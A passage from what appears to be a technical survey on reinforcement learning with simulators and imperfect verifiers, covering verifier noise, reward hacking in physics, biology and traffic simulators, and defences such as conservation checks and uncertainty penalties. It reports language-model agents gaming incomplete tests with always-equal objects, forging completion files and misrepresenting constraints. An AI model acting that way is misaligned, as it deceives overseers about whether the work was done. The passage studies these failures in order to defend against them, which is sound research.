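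Simulators can also grade a program that a language model writes. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve the equations of heat flow, fluid flow and similar processes. A program that crashes or returns invalid numbers earns nothing. Otherwise, the main part of its reward is

R = exp(−error ÷ T)

The error is the relative distance from a trusted numerical solution, and T sets how strict the score is. With T at 0.1, an error of 1% earns 0.90, an error of 10% earns 0.37 and an error of 50% earns less than 0.01. If every program that runs earned the same reward, all the programs in a group of four working ones would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them, even if one was far more accurate. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the graded reward beat a reward for merely running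 by 8 to 13 percentage points and reduced average error by 38%.

### Agents that use engineering and chemistry software

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses other software. In *SimuAgent*, Liang and Zhao (2026) trained one to build models in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate machines and control systems. Because rewards are rare in such long tasks, their method also uses the agent's written reflections on its attempts as intermediate feedback. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on 5,300 modelling tasks that Liang and Zhao assembled themselves. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how the agent compares with current models.

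*RetroAgent* (2026) rewards an agent for planning a chemical synthesis only if it finds a complete route from a target molecule back to available ingredients. The agent loses 0.02 points for each call beyond 20 to a model that proposes single reactions, and 0.02 points for each step of depth beyond 20. Each of the two penalties is capped at 0.3. The score measures whether the route is complete and short, but not whether the proposed reactions would work in the lab.

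*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains an agent to use chemistry tools by comparing its sequence of calls with a known correct one. One version of the reward gives equal weight to the calls and the final answer. A program computes the score, so there is no learned judge whose errors the agent could exploit, but developers have to supply the correct sequence for every training question.

In chemical process design, researchers often use the simulator to check designs rather than to supply a training reward. *Context is all you need* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for process design remains limited to simplified models. The most detailed recent agent, presented in *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is designed to turn written requests into working simulations of chemical plants. It learned from worked examples, without reinforcement learning. Automatic checks reject designs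 with problems such as missing connections or equations that the software can't solve.

The agent passed every check on 75 of 82 test requests. This shows that the simulations ran, but not that they represented the plants the users had asked for. The connections between units scored 0.78 out of 1 for how well they matched the reference designs. If developers rewarded a model only for passing the checks, it could receive the full reward for a working simulation of the wrong plant.

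### Correcting the simulator

*CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the simulator itself. The original simulator, CellFlux, takes a microscope image of untreated cells and generates an image of how they might look after treatment with a drug. Some of CellFlux's images look realistic but are biologically impossible, such as those with a nucleus outside its cell.

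Wu and colleagues scored the generated images in seven ways. One is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the drug's correct mode of action, such as disrupting the cell's internal skeleton. Another measures how completely the cytoplasm, the material inside the cell, encloses the nucleus. The other five compare the roundness of nuclei, and the size and number of nuclei and cells, with the averages for real images.

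All seven scores improved. The mode-of-action score rose from 0.26 to 0.34, and the enclosure score from 0.88 to 0.96. Training on one score alone could make others worse. When the mode-of-action score was the only reward, it reached 0.41, but the nucleus size score fell from −2.21 to −3.32.

The seven scores alone can't show that the simulator is better, because they were also the training rewards. Of two standard measures of similarity to real images, one worsened from 20.4 to 24.0 (lower is better) and the other barely changed.

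The size and number scores also have a flaw. The score for the number of nuclei is

score = −(number in the image − average number in real images)² ÷ variance in real images

Real images average about −1 on this score, by the definition of variance. CellFluxRL's images average −0.53, or −0.28 when the best of four is selected each time, so they are closer to the average than real images are. A simulator that makes cells too uniform could hide the unusual cells that survive a treatment.

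### Can a model become more accurate than its verifier?

The central objection to this kind of training is that a learner can't be more accurate than whatever scores it. In Cai and colleagues' system, this is partly true by design. Part of the reward compares how far a solution departs from the governing equation with how far the reference solution does. A program whose departure is 50% smaller than the reference's loses as much reward as one whose departure is 50% larger. This stops programs from earning extra reward for fitting the equation more closely than the reference does, but it also penalizes solutions that really are better.

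The objection is wrong if the verifier's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by

J = share of right answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3. Right answers get more reward on average, so they become more common with training. In their theory, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In their programming experiments with artificial errors, training also switched from improving the model to making it worse when J fell below zero. The theory also requires the model to produce a right answer occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

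Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of incorrect scores by reversing the scores of whole groups of answers at random. Reversing a fraction p of groups shrinks the average advantage to 1 − 2p times its correct value, so reversing 20% leaves 60% of it. A model trained with correct scores scored 0.89 on programming problems. Reversing 20% of groups during training lowered this result by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Results varied between runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

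A simulator's errors usually repeat rather than varying randomly in this way. Suppose AARS does affect ATAD2B, but the verifier puts the probability at 0.1. It will score "yes" at 0.1 and "no" at 0.9 each time the question comes up, so more training makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question appeared, and they acknowledge that this doesn't represent a verifier that is consistently wrong about some questions.

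They also tried language models as judges, whose mistakes depend on the answer. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 when real tests scored the programs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.70. Each result comes from a single run. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta (2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, it can stop improving or collapse, even if those answers are rare at first.

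A model can still outdo a verifier with fixed errors if those errors have no pattern. If the verifier is wrong about one gene pair in five, scattered at random, a model that learns the general rule from the other four may apply it correctly to the fifth. But when the errors cover a whole family of genes, the model is likely to learn the wrong rule for that family. Finding out which happened in rbio1 would require comparing the language model with its verifier on the same questions, but the paper's main results table has no row for the small network that served as the verifier.

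One reply to the objection is to combine verifiers. Suppose two verifiers are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on only 4% and give opposing rewards on 32%. If they learned from the same data, they may be wrong on the same 20%.

Istrate and colleagues tested combinations on a fifth of the training data. The network's predictions alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.79, experimental results alone gave 0.80, and a random mixture gave 0.83. The two sources covered different questions, so part of the gain may have come from seeing more questions. The network was also trained on experiments of the same kind, so the two sources probably share some errors.

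Another approach is to score answers against established knowledge. Istrate and colleagues rewarded answers that agreed with the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. This helped the model find more real effects but also produced more false positives. Training on the database first and then on experiments worked better than the reverse order, in which the database seemed to weaken what the model had learned from experiments.

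An answer that agrees with established knowledge is plausible but may still be wrong. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) found that biologically plausible reasoning was not enough for reliable predictions about perturbed cells. Showing the model earlier cases in which the same gene did and did not respond improved its predictions.

*CellDuality* trains a model without an outside verifier. The model predicts how a cell will respond to a drug, then infers the drug from its own prediction, and the reward is higher the closer the inferred drug is to the real one. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar perturbations but did not fully match training on correct answers. A model could also earn a high reward while making a consistent mistake, such as always predicting the opposite of a drug's real effect and reversing the error when it infers the drug.

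The strongest reply is to run occasional experiments, which provide new information about the questions the verifier gets wrong and let a laboratory estimate how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses such error rates to correct rewards. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the corrected reward is (r − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In group-relative training, however, shifting and rescaling all rewards by the same amounts leaves every advantage unchanged, so the correction affects comparisons within a group only if the error rates differ between kinds of answers, such as "yes" and "no".

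Experiments can also improve the verifier. *CellCanon* (2026) links a cell model's predictions and explanations to a shared record that new measurements can revise. Each knockdown experiment provides a lot of data, because sequencing shows how thousands of genes responded. Testing only the questions on which the two independent verifiers above disagree would find four-fifths of each one's errors. It would miss the errors they share, so a laboratory should also choose some experiments at random.

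## How trained policies exploit their simulators

Policies that control simulated industrial plants or treat simulated patients can exploit faults in the simulator, earning a high reward without the real-world result that the reward stands for. Machine-learning researchers usually call this *reward hacking*. A language model does the same when it learns to produce wrong answers that its verifier accepts. Reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces any behavior that raised the reward, even if the reward rose only because of a mistake in the simulator.

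### Four faults and their signs

A reward can leave out something its designers care about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a case from a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils for nuclear fusion research. A trained policy kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known to avoid those coils, but the reward did not account for strain. The researchers removed the coils from the policy's permitted actions and retrained it.

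An omission like this does not show in the reward curve, which rises as expected. The trajectories are physically possible, and the policy achieves what the reward measures. The harm appears only in a quantity the reward excludes, so engineers will miss it unless they record that quantity separately.

A simulator can also respond wrongly in states the policy reaches, as the cooled reactor's simulator would at 370 kelvin if its activation energy were too low. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller found ways of moving that stopped monsters from shooting fireballs in the imitation but not in the real game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in learning from logged data, where the learned value estimates are far too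 high for some actions the data don't cover, so the policy chooses those actions.

When a policy exploits its simulator, the simulated reward keeps rising while results on the real system stop improving or get worse. Individual trajectories may look plausible, but the policy spends more and more time in states that the calibration data did not cover. A second model fitted to the same data will often predict different outcomes in those states.

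Numerical and software defects can reward a policy for physically impossible results. The invented bioreactor from the section on biological simulators holds 1,000 litres, with 10 grams of cells per litre. Suppose its simulator uses one-hour steps, calculates growth from the sugar level at the start of each step, and resets any negative sugar level to zero. A policy adds 100 grams of sugar in one hour and none in the next. During the second hour, the simulated cells grow by 500 grams, although 100 grams of sugar can support only 50. That growth would require 1,000 grams of sugar, but the reset hides the 900-gram shortfall. If the policy repeats this every two hours, it gets ten times the possible yield from its sugar. With six-minute steps, the same 100 grams of sugar produces the correct 50 grams of cells.

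When the learner first comes across a simulator defect, the reward often jumps suddenly, and the trajectories that follow repeat one odd action or violate a conservation law. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If a few hand-written lines of code produce the same jump, the cause is in the simulator, not the learning algorithm.

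Finally, a policy may be able to influence how it is scored. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. Similarly, if the thermometer in a plant's vessel sits next to the feed pipe, a policy could lower the reading with bursts of cold feed while the rest of the vessel stays hot.

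When a policy exploits its simulator, its training score diverges from an independent score. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. The share of these tests passed rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests not used in training, the share peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. In one example, an early version of the model sorted a list as requested. A later version returned an object that the test program would treat as equal to any answer, and acknowledged in its written reasoning that this did not solve the problem.

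### Why optimization finds errors that average zero

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose 1,000 policies would all give the same yield in reality, and the simulator's yield estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The policy that looks best is the one with the largest positive error, and on average the simulator overestimates its yield by about 6.5 points. The average overestimate is 5.0 points with 100 policies and 3.1 with 10.

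Errors are rarely independent, because similar policies visit similar states and meet the same mistakes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), each error can be split into a part that all the policies share and a part that belongs to one policy:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Choosing the best-looking policy selects for a lucky own part only, so the exaggeration shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

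| Policies compared | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The error shared by all policies remains. At a correlation of 0.9, it has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so a simulator may easily overrate every policy by 2 points. Comparing policies within that simulator can't reveal this.

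If all the policies are equally good, the mistake leads only to disappointment, but if they differ, it also reduces yield. Suppose the true yields of the 1,000 policies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking policy then appears about 7.2 points above average, but its true yield is only 1.4 points above average. With a perfect simulator, the engineers would have found a policy 3.2 points above average.

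These figures assume normally distributed errors, which are seldom extreme, but software defects produce rare, very large errors. If one policy in 1,000 triggers a defect that inflates its score by 50 points, the average error rises by only 0.05 points, and a check of 20 randomly chosen policies has a 98% chance of missing the defect. A search through 1,000 policies has a 63% chance of including at least one that triggers it, and will then almost certainly choose such a policy.

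Training is also more than a choice from a fixed list. Each update moves the policy in the direction that raises

simulated return = true return + error

Early in training, the true return usually has a steeper slope than the simulator's error, so the policy improves on the real process. Near the best real policy, the true return is almost flat, so any slope in the error pushes the policy away from it. Correlated errors do harm here because neighbouring policies share much of their error, which forms a smooth slope that the learner can climb. If the errors were unrelated, the learner could find each overestimate only by chance.

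### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is an early systematic study of exploitation that focuses on faults in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on proxy rewards, then scored them on the true rewards to find out whether more capable learners do better or worse when the proxy is flawed.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models" uses four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic simulator, whose population is modelled on Austin, Texas, the policy receives each day's test results and can raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose simulator, which extends one from the universities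 of Virginia and Padova, the policy sets an insulin dose every five minutes using the past four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues built nine pairs of rewards, each a true reward and a proxy for it. Some proxies gave one aim too little weight, some measured a different quantity from the true reward, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

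| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
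| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the policy's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As checks, they also varied training length in Riverraid, the precision of the cars' actions in traffic and the amount of testing in the pandemic. In five of the nine pairs, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

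The policy's behaviour also typically changed at each sharp drop. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the highway a little, while larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. In a hypothetical case with 20 cars, merging slows all of them to 25 metres per second. If two cars instead wait on the ramp while the other 18 drive at 30, the average is 27, so stopping the cars scores higher even though those two never reach their destinations.

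The checks mostly agreed with the main result. In the traffic simulator, more precise actions left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, more testing slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists that flaw as harmless for larger networks.

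Two of the five cases are less clearly failures than the traffic jam. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care numbers and average restrictions low. The true reward was lower because it includes the political cost of restricting people before many are visibly ill. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who could afford the insulin would prefer the larger network's policy.

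A flawed proxy reward can still correlate positively with the true reward. Over 30 runs of each policy, the correlation was positive in most cases, including several in which training on the proxy lowered the true reward. It was usually weaker after training than near the start, and it was negative only when average speed was used as the proxy for commuting time.

Both rewards came from the same simulator in every experiment, so the study doesn't test exploitation of wrong dynamics. It did accidentally turn up one software bug, which some Riverraid policies exploited. The bug held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, so these policies earned a reward for surviving without shooting.

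### What later work confirmed and limited

True reward also fell in later experiments on the same simulators. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared policies trained on one proxy in each simulator with an ordinary policy that had not been optimized for the proxy. In the pandemic simulator, the ordinary policy imitated strategies that governments had used, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which reuses these simulators. The next table gives median true rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better.

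| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues also reversed the rewards in the glucose simulator, so that the proxy emphasized saving money on insulin and the true reward was the patient's health. The policy trained on this proxy left glucose levels far outside the healthy range, and its true reward was about eight times worse than the ordinary policy's. Almost anyone would consider this a failure, so the result no longer depends on siding with a particular patient.

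These experiments compared training methods rather than network sizes, so they support the fall in true reward but provide little evidence about sharp transitions. The best later parallel on size comes from language models, where Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models trained on a proxy reward began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. A model can use such reasoning to solve a problem honestly as well as to trick a test, so the observation is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results on size but does not confirm a sharp threshold.

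Whether a learner exploits a fault depends on whether it encounters the fault, as well as on the fault's size. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) planted a fault in the reward of a simulated robot arm. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal it, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it once the arm's target happened to fall in the faulty region. A policy may therefore behave well for a long time and then change after a single episode in which it happens to encounter a fault.

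Laidlaw and colleagues argue that exploitation happens when optimization takes a policy into situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour, where the proxy and the true reward no longer agree. Cars that wait on a ramp forever are an example. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, measured how often trained policies reached combinations of state and action that an ordinary policy never did. They found some in the traffic simulator but none in the pandemic or glucose simulators, though they caution that their neural network detector may have missed rare ones. If the finding is right, a policy can do harm by entering familiar situations too often or too rarely, and an alarm that responds only to new states would miss this.

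Pan and colleagues also cautioned that sharp transitions come with little warning. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Later results on language models are more encouraging. *SimHack* (2026) confirms that the rate of exploitation at the start of training poorly predicts when exploitation will become dominant, but its method predicted the onset in new runs with reasonable accuracy after learning from a few complete training runs. Beigi and colleagues could also forecast later exploitation by asking a partly trained model what the tests would accept, even while it was still solving most problems without exploiting the tests. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for a controller that outputs only valve positions.

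### Exploits in physics engines, design tools and biology

Researchers knew of such behaviour long before they studied it systematically. In 2020, Lehman and colleagues published a collection of cases, mainly from programs that imitate evolution. In one case, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back to move without its feet touching the ground. That year, Baker and colleagues also reported on simulated agents that played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the playing area. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the physics engine let agents propel themselves without touching the ground.

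Most of the exploits in Dharna and colleagues' newer collection also happened in games, simulated robots or language-model training. This probably reflects how easy exploits are to see in those settings. Anyone watching a racing boat can see that it is going in circles instead of finishing the race, but if a reactor model overstates yield by 4%, the inflated yield looks like a good result.

In engineering design, running only a few simulations can limit how much lucky errors inflate the best result. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) let language-model agents redesign a stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open, using finite-element simulation. This method divides a part into a mesh of small pieces and calculates the forces on each, so a mesh that is too coarse can make a design look better than it is. An agent and a conventional optimizer together reduced the quantity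 they were minimizing to 20% below its value for the original design. The agents could run only 15 simulations. By the calculation above, the best-looking of 15 equally good designs appears about 1.7 standard deviations too good, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

Agents that run software can also skip the simulation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts exploits by such agents into six categories. One is forging the markers or files that show a step is complete. Another is inflating a figure the agent reports about itself, such as its program's speed. An agent asked to optimize a chemical plant could do either, for example by writing a results file for a simulation it never ran.

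In the clearest recent case from biology, human teams in Arc Institute's 2025 challenge raised their scores by exaggerating their models' predictions, as the section on biological simulators describes. A policy rewarded with the same score could learn to do the same. Molecule design has a similar weakness. Many docking programs estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein by adding up the contacts between the two. Larger molecules make more contacts, so rewarding a policy only for the docking score favors larger molecules, even ones too large to work as drugs.

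### Does higher fidelity help?

A more accurate simulator reduces exploitation of wrong dynamics. If the standard deviation of the errors in the earlier example falls from 2 points to 1, the exaggeration for the best of 1,000 policies falls from 6.5 points to 3.2. Searching a million policies would raise it to 4.9, which is still below 6.5. Smaller time steps and better solvers also remove many numerical defects.

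Making a simulator more accurate does not fix a flawed reward or a scorer that the learner can influence. The real tokamak has perfect fidelity, and the policy still strained it. Dharna and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on real hardware. The score rewarded any signal that looked stable for two milliseconds. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened in a simulation of the circuit alone, which would have contained no radio waves.

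Adding detail to a simulator can also add faults. A simulator that models pumps, valves, sensors and operators has more code that could be wrong than one with two balance equations, and more parts that could be inconsistent with each other. The StarCraft battle simulator in Dharna and colleagues' collection combined a commercial game with a layer of research software. Policies learned to leave the area the research software controlled, and the game's built-in player took over and fought for them.

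The exploitation that remains in a good simulator is harder to notice. An engineer who hopes to raise yield by 3 points will distrust a simulated gain of 20 but will probably accept one of 3.2, even if all of it is error. Crude faults also produce absurd trajectories, such as cells that grow without sugar, while small errors in a reaction rate produce trajectories that look like good control. Higher fidelity therefore probably makes exploitation both less harmful and harder to notice. None of the experiments above tested this directly. A direct test would train the same learner on several versions of one simulator that differ only in accuracy.

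The absence of known exploits in a simulator is weak evidence that it has none. The dungeon game NetHack had been used as a training environment for years when Klissarov and colleagues' policy reached a 40% success rate at finding a character called the Oracle, a task on which earlier methods had often failed. The policy had learned to eat a hallucinogenic mould that sometimes made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted these lookalikes as successes. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and Klissarov's team suspected that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly.

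## Making a simulator harder to exploit

A team cannot remove every fault from a simulator, so it also has to keep the learner away from the remaining faults and notice when the learner finds one. Checks on the simulator's arithmetic take almost no work and should be running before training starts. Changes to the reward take more work, and attacks on the simulator need a trained policy and some expert time.

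### Checks on the physics

In the hypothetical bioreactor, a policy got ten times the highest possible yield because the simulator reset negative sugar levels to zero. A mass balance would have caught this within two hours of simulated time. After each step, a separate program takes the sugar in the tank at the start, adds the feed, subtracts what the new cells must have used, and compares the result with the simulator's sugar level. In the faulty hour, the balance gives −900 grams, while the simulator's value is 0. Any gap larger than rounding error should end the run and cancel its reward.

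A mass or energy balance catches only errors that break a conservation law. For example, the cooled reactor's simulator with the wrong activation energy accounts for all the chemical and all the heat but still predicts the wrong reaction rate at 370 kelvin.

To find solver errors, engineers can repeat 1% of the training runs with time steps a tenth as long, which adds about 10% to the computation. Some of these should be the highest-scoring runs, because a random sample will usually miss a defect that only one policy in 1,000 triggers. If the return changes noticeably, the original steps were too long. But both versions solve the same equations, so the comparison can't detect errors in the equations themselves.

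The environment should also apply the plant's limits to every action, for example by raising a request for coolant at 270 kelvin to the minimum of 285. If the simulator reaches an impossible state, such as a negative concentration, it should stop with an error instead of correcting the number and continuing, because such a state is evidence of a fault.

Finally, a run should end when it leaves the validity range. The range has to be defined over combinations of variables, because 354 kelvin and 0.9 moles per litre may each appear in the data but never together. As with the reactor's temperature limit, the designer must make sure that ending a run early never increases the agent's total reward. This defence also keeps the agent from using any better operating point outside the range until someone collects data there.

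### Keeping the score out of the learner's reach

If a policy can use bursts of cold feed to make a thermometer read lower than the temperature of the whole vessel, the environment can calculate the reward from the simulated temperature of the whole vessel and give the policy only the thermometer reading. This works only if the simulator models the two temperatures separately. A model that treats the vessel as perfectly mixed has only one temperature, so the policy can't discover this exploit in training or learn to avoid it from a penalty.

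When an agent runs engineering software, the scoring program should take the agent's design and run the simulation itself, where the agent can't write files, so that the agent can't forge the results.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement for customer-support agents at Uber. The main reward depends on the final state of a simulated database, not on what the agent writes to the customer. The environment also compares the number of records at the start and end of each run to catch agents that create spurious records. When rewards depended on outcomes alone, the agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded runs and fabricated something in about 3.8%. The score did not cover this behaviour, so the team added separate checks for it. Arora and colleagues claim that their framework reduces reward hacking, but they don't compare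 agents trained with and without these checks.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Engineers can often build several models that fit the available data equally well. Where data are plentiful, the models make similar predictions, and where data are scarce, they tend to disagree. The penalty uses this disagreement as a warning:

penalized reward = reward − λ × u

Here u is the uncertainty about what the action will do, and λ (lambda) sets how much that uncertainty counts. One simple measure of u is the largest difference between any two models' predictions. If three models predict 352, 353 and 357 kelvin, u is 5 kelvin.

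Suppose policy A scores 100 on average across the models, with a disagreement of 12, and policy B scores 95 with a disagreement of 2. With λ at 1, A's penalized score is 88 and B's is 93, so B wins. The two tie when λ is 0.5, and A wins below that. Penalizing disagreement can lead to a lower real score. If A would really have scored 97 and B 95, choosing B loses 2 points.

The models don't have to be neural networks. The two versions of the cooled reactor with different activation energies agree at 350 kelvin but not at 370, so a penalty on their disagreement would discourage the policy from running hot. (The same set of models can serve for domain randomization, which trains one policy across all of them.)

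Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave the idea a mathematical basis for policies that learn from logged data. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, then a policy's penalized return in the model can't exceed its real return. They also proved that

real return of the learned policy ≥ real return of any other policy − 2 × that policy's total penalty

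If the current controller scores 90 in the real plant and its total penalty in the model is 1, the learned policy must score at least 88. The current controller usually has a small penalty because the data came from running it.

Nobody knows the model's true error, so MOPO estimates it. It trains several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also measures the spread that a single network predicts rather than how much the networks disagree, so a fermentation whose yield varies randomly can have a large standard deviation even if engineers understand it well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that researchers have interpreted the penalty as a measure of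 noise, missing data, or both.

The penalty still helped in most of the tests. On 12 sets of logged data from simulated robots, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, MOPO averaged 36.7, while largely the same method without the penalty averaged 23.5. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12, although many of the results varied widely between runs. The exception was a hopping robot with data that mixed expert runs with mediocre ones. It scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without it, while a policy that simply imitated the data scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover the expert performance in its data.

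A policy trained with a penalty can still learn behavior that isn't in the data. In another test, the data came from a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's policy scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the data and 14 for a policy trained without the penalty.

Some methods end a simulated run early instead of reducing the reward. *UNIQ* (2026) describes an earlier method that marks states where models disagree as a "HALT" region and heavily penalizes entering it. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. However, in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method for making trained policies more robust beat its baseline only when it stopped simulated runs where models disagreed.

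*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ends a run when the uncertainty at one step is too high or when small uncertainties have added up over many steps. The second rule matters for long processes such as fermentations, where every step can look safe while the forecast drifts. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real movement and substantially outperformed a predictive controller.

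### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The models' predictions then differ from their common average by only about 0.6 points, less than a third of the typical error. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help.

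Both versions of the simulated reactor include only one reaction. If an unwanted second reaction starts at 365 kelvin, both will fail to predict it, however closely they agree. Similarly, five networks trained on the same patients' records could all wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that their models have no shared bias of this kind where the models' uncertainty is low enough.

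One remedy is to include models built on different assumptions, such as a mechanistic model alongside a learned one, or two formulas for the reaction rate. Their shared errors should be smaller, although their builders may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same sources.

A second test is to compare the uncertainty estimate u with the models' actual errors on measurements they were not trained on. If the errors are typically three times as large as u, the penalty is too small. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that poor uncertainty estimates often make penalized policies worse. This test covers only recorded conditions, and a policy that exploits a fault in the simulator may be operating outside them.

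The best answer is therefore to run new experiments under the conditions the policy steers toward. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this with their robot by running the current policy, adding the measurements to the data, retraining the models and then training the policy again. A reactor team could raise the temperature a few kelvin at a time and check each prediction before going further. The second reaction would then appear as a gap between the prediction and the measurement, even though the models agreed with one another. Where such experiments would be dangerous, as with large insulin doses, the objection remains largely unanswered.

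### Staying close to a trusted policy

Accurate models don't help if the reward is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues address that case by starting from a policy people already trust, such as the current controller. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

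Average traffic speed meets the definition of a proxy because, in ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The reverse of the true reward is not a proxy, so a policy trained on it would be bad but would not be a case of reward hacking. The threshold is also practical, since a policy that falls below it is worse than the old controller. However, a policy that exploits a fault but still beats a poor controller doesn't count as reward hacking.

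The defence is to penalize the new policy for differing from the trusted one. A common penalty, used in training language models, compares the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. But for a controller, small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes stays close to the trusted policy by this measure while the patient's glucose climbs far out of range.

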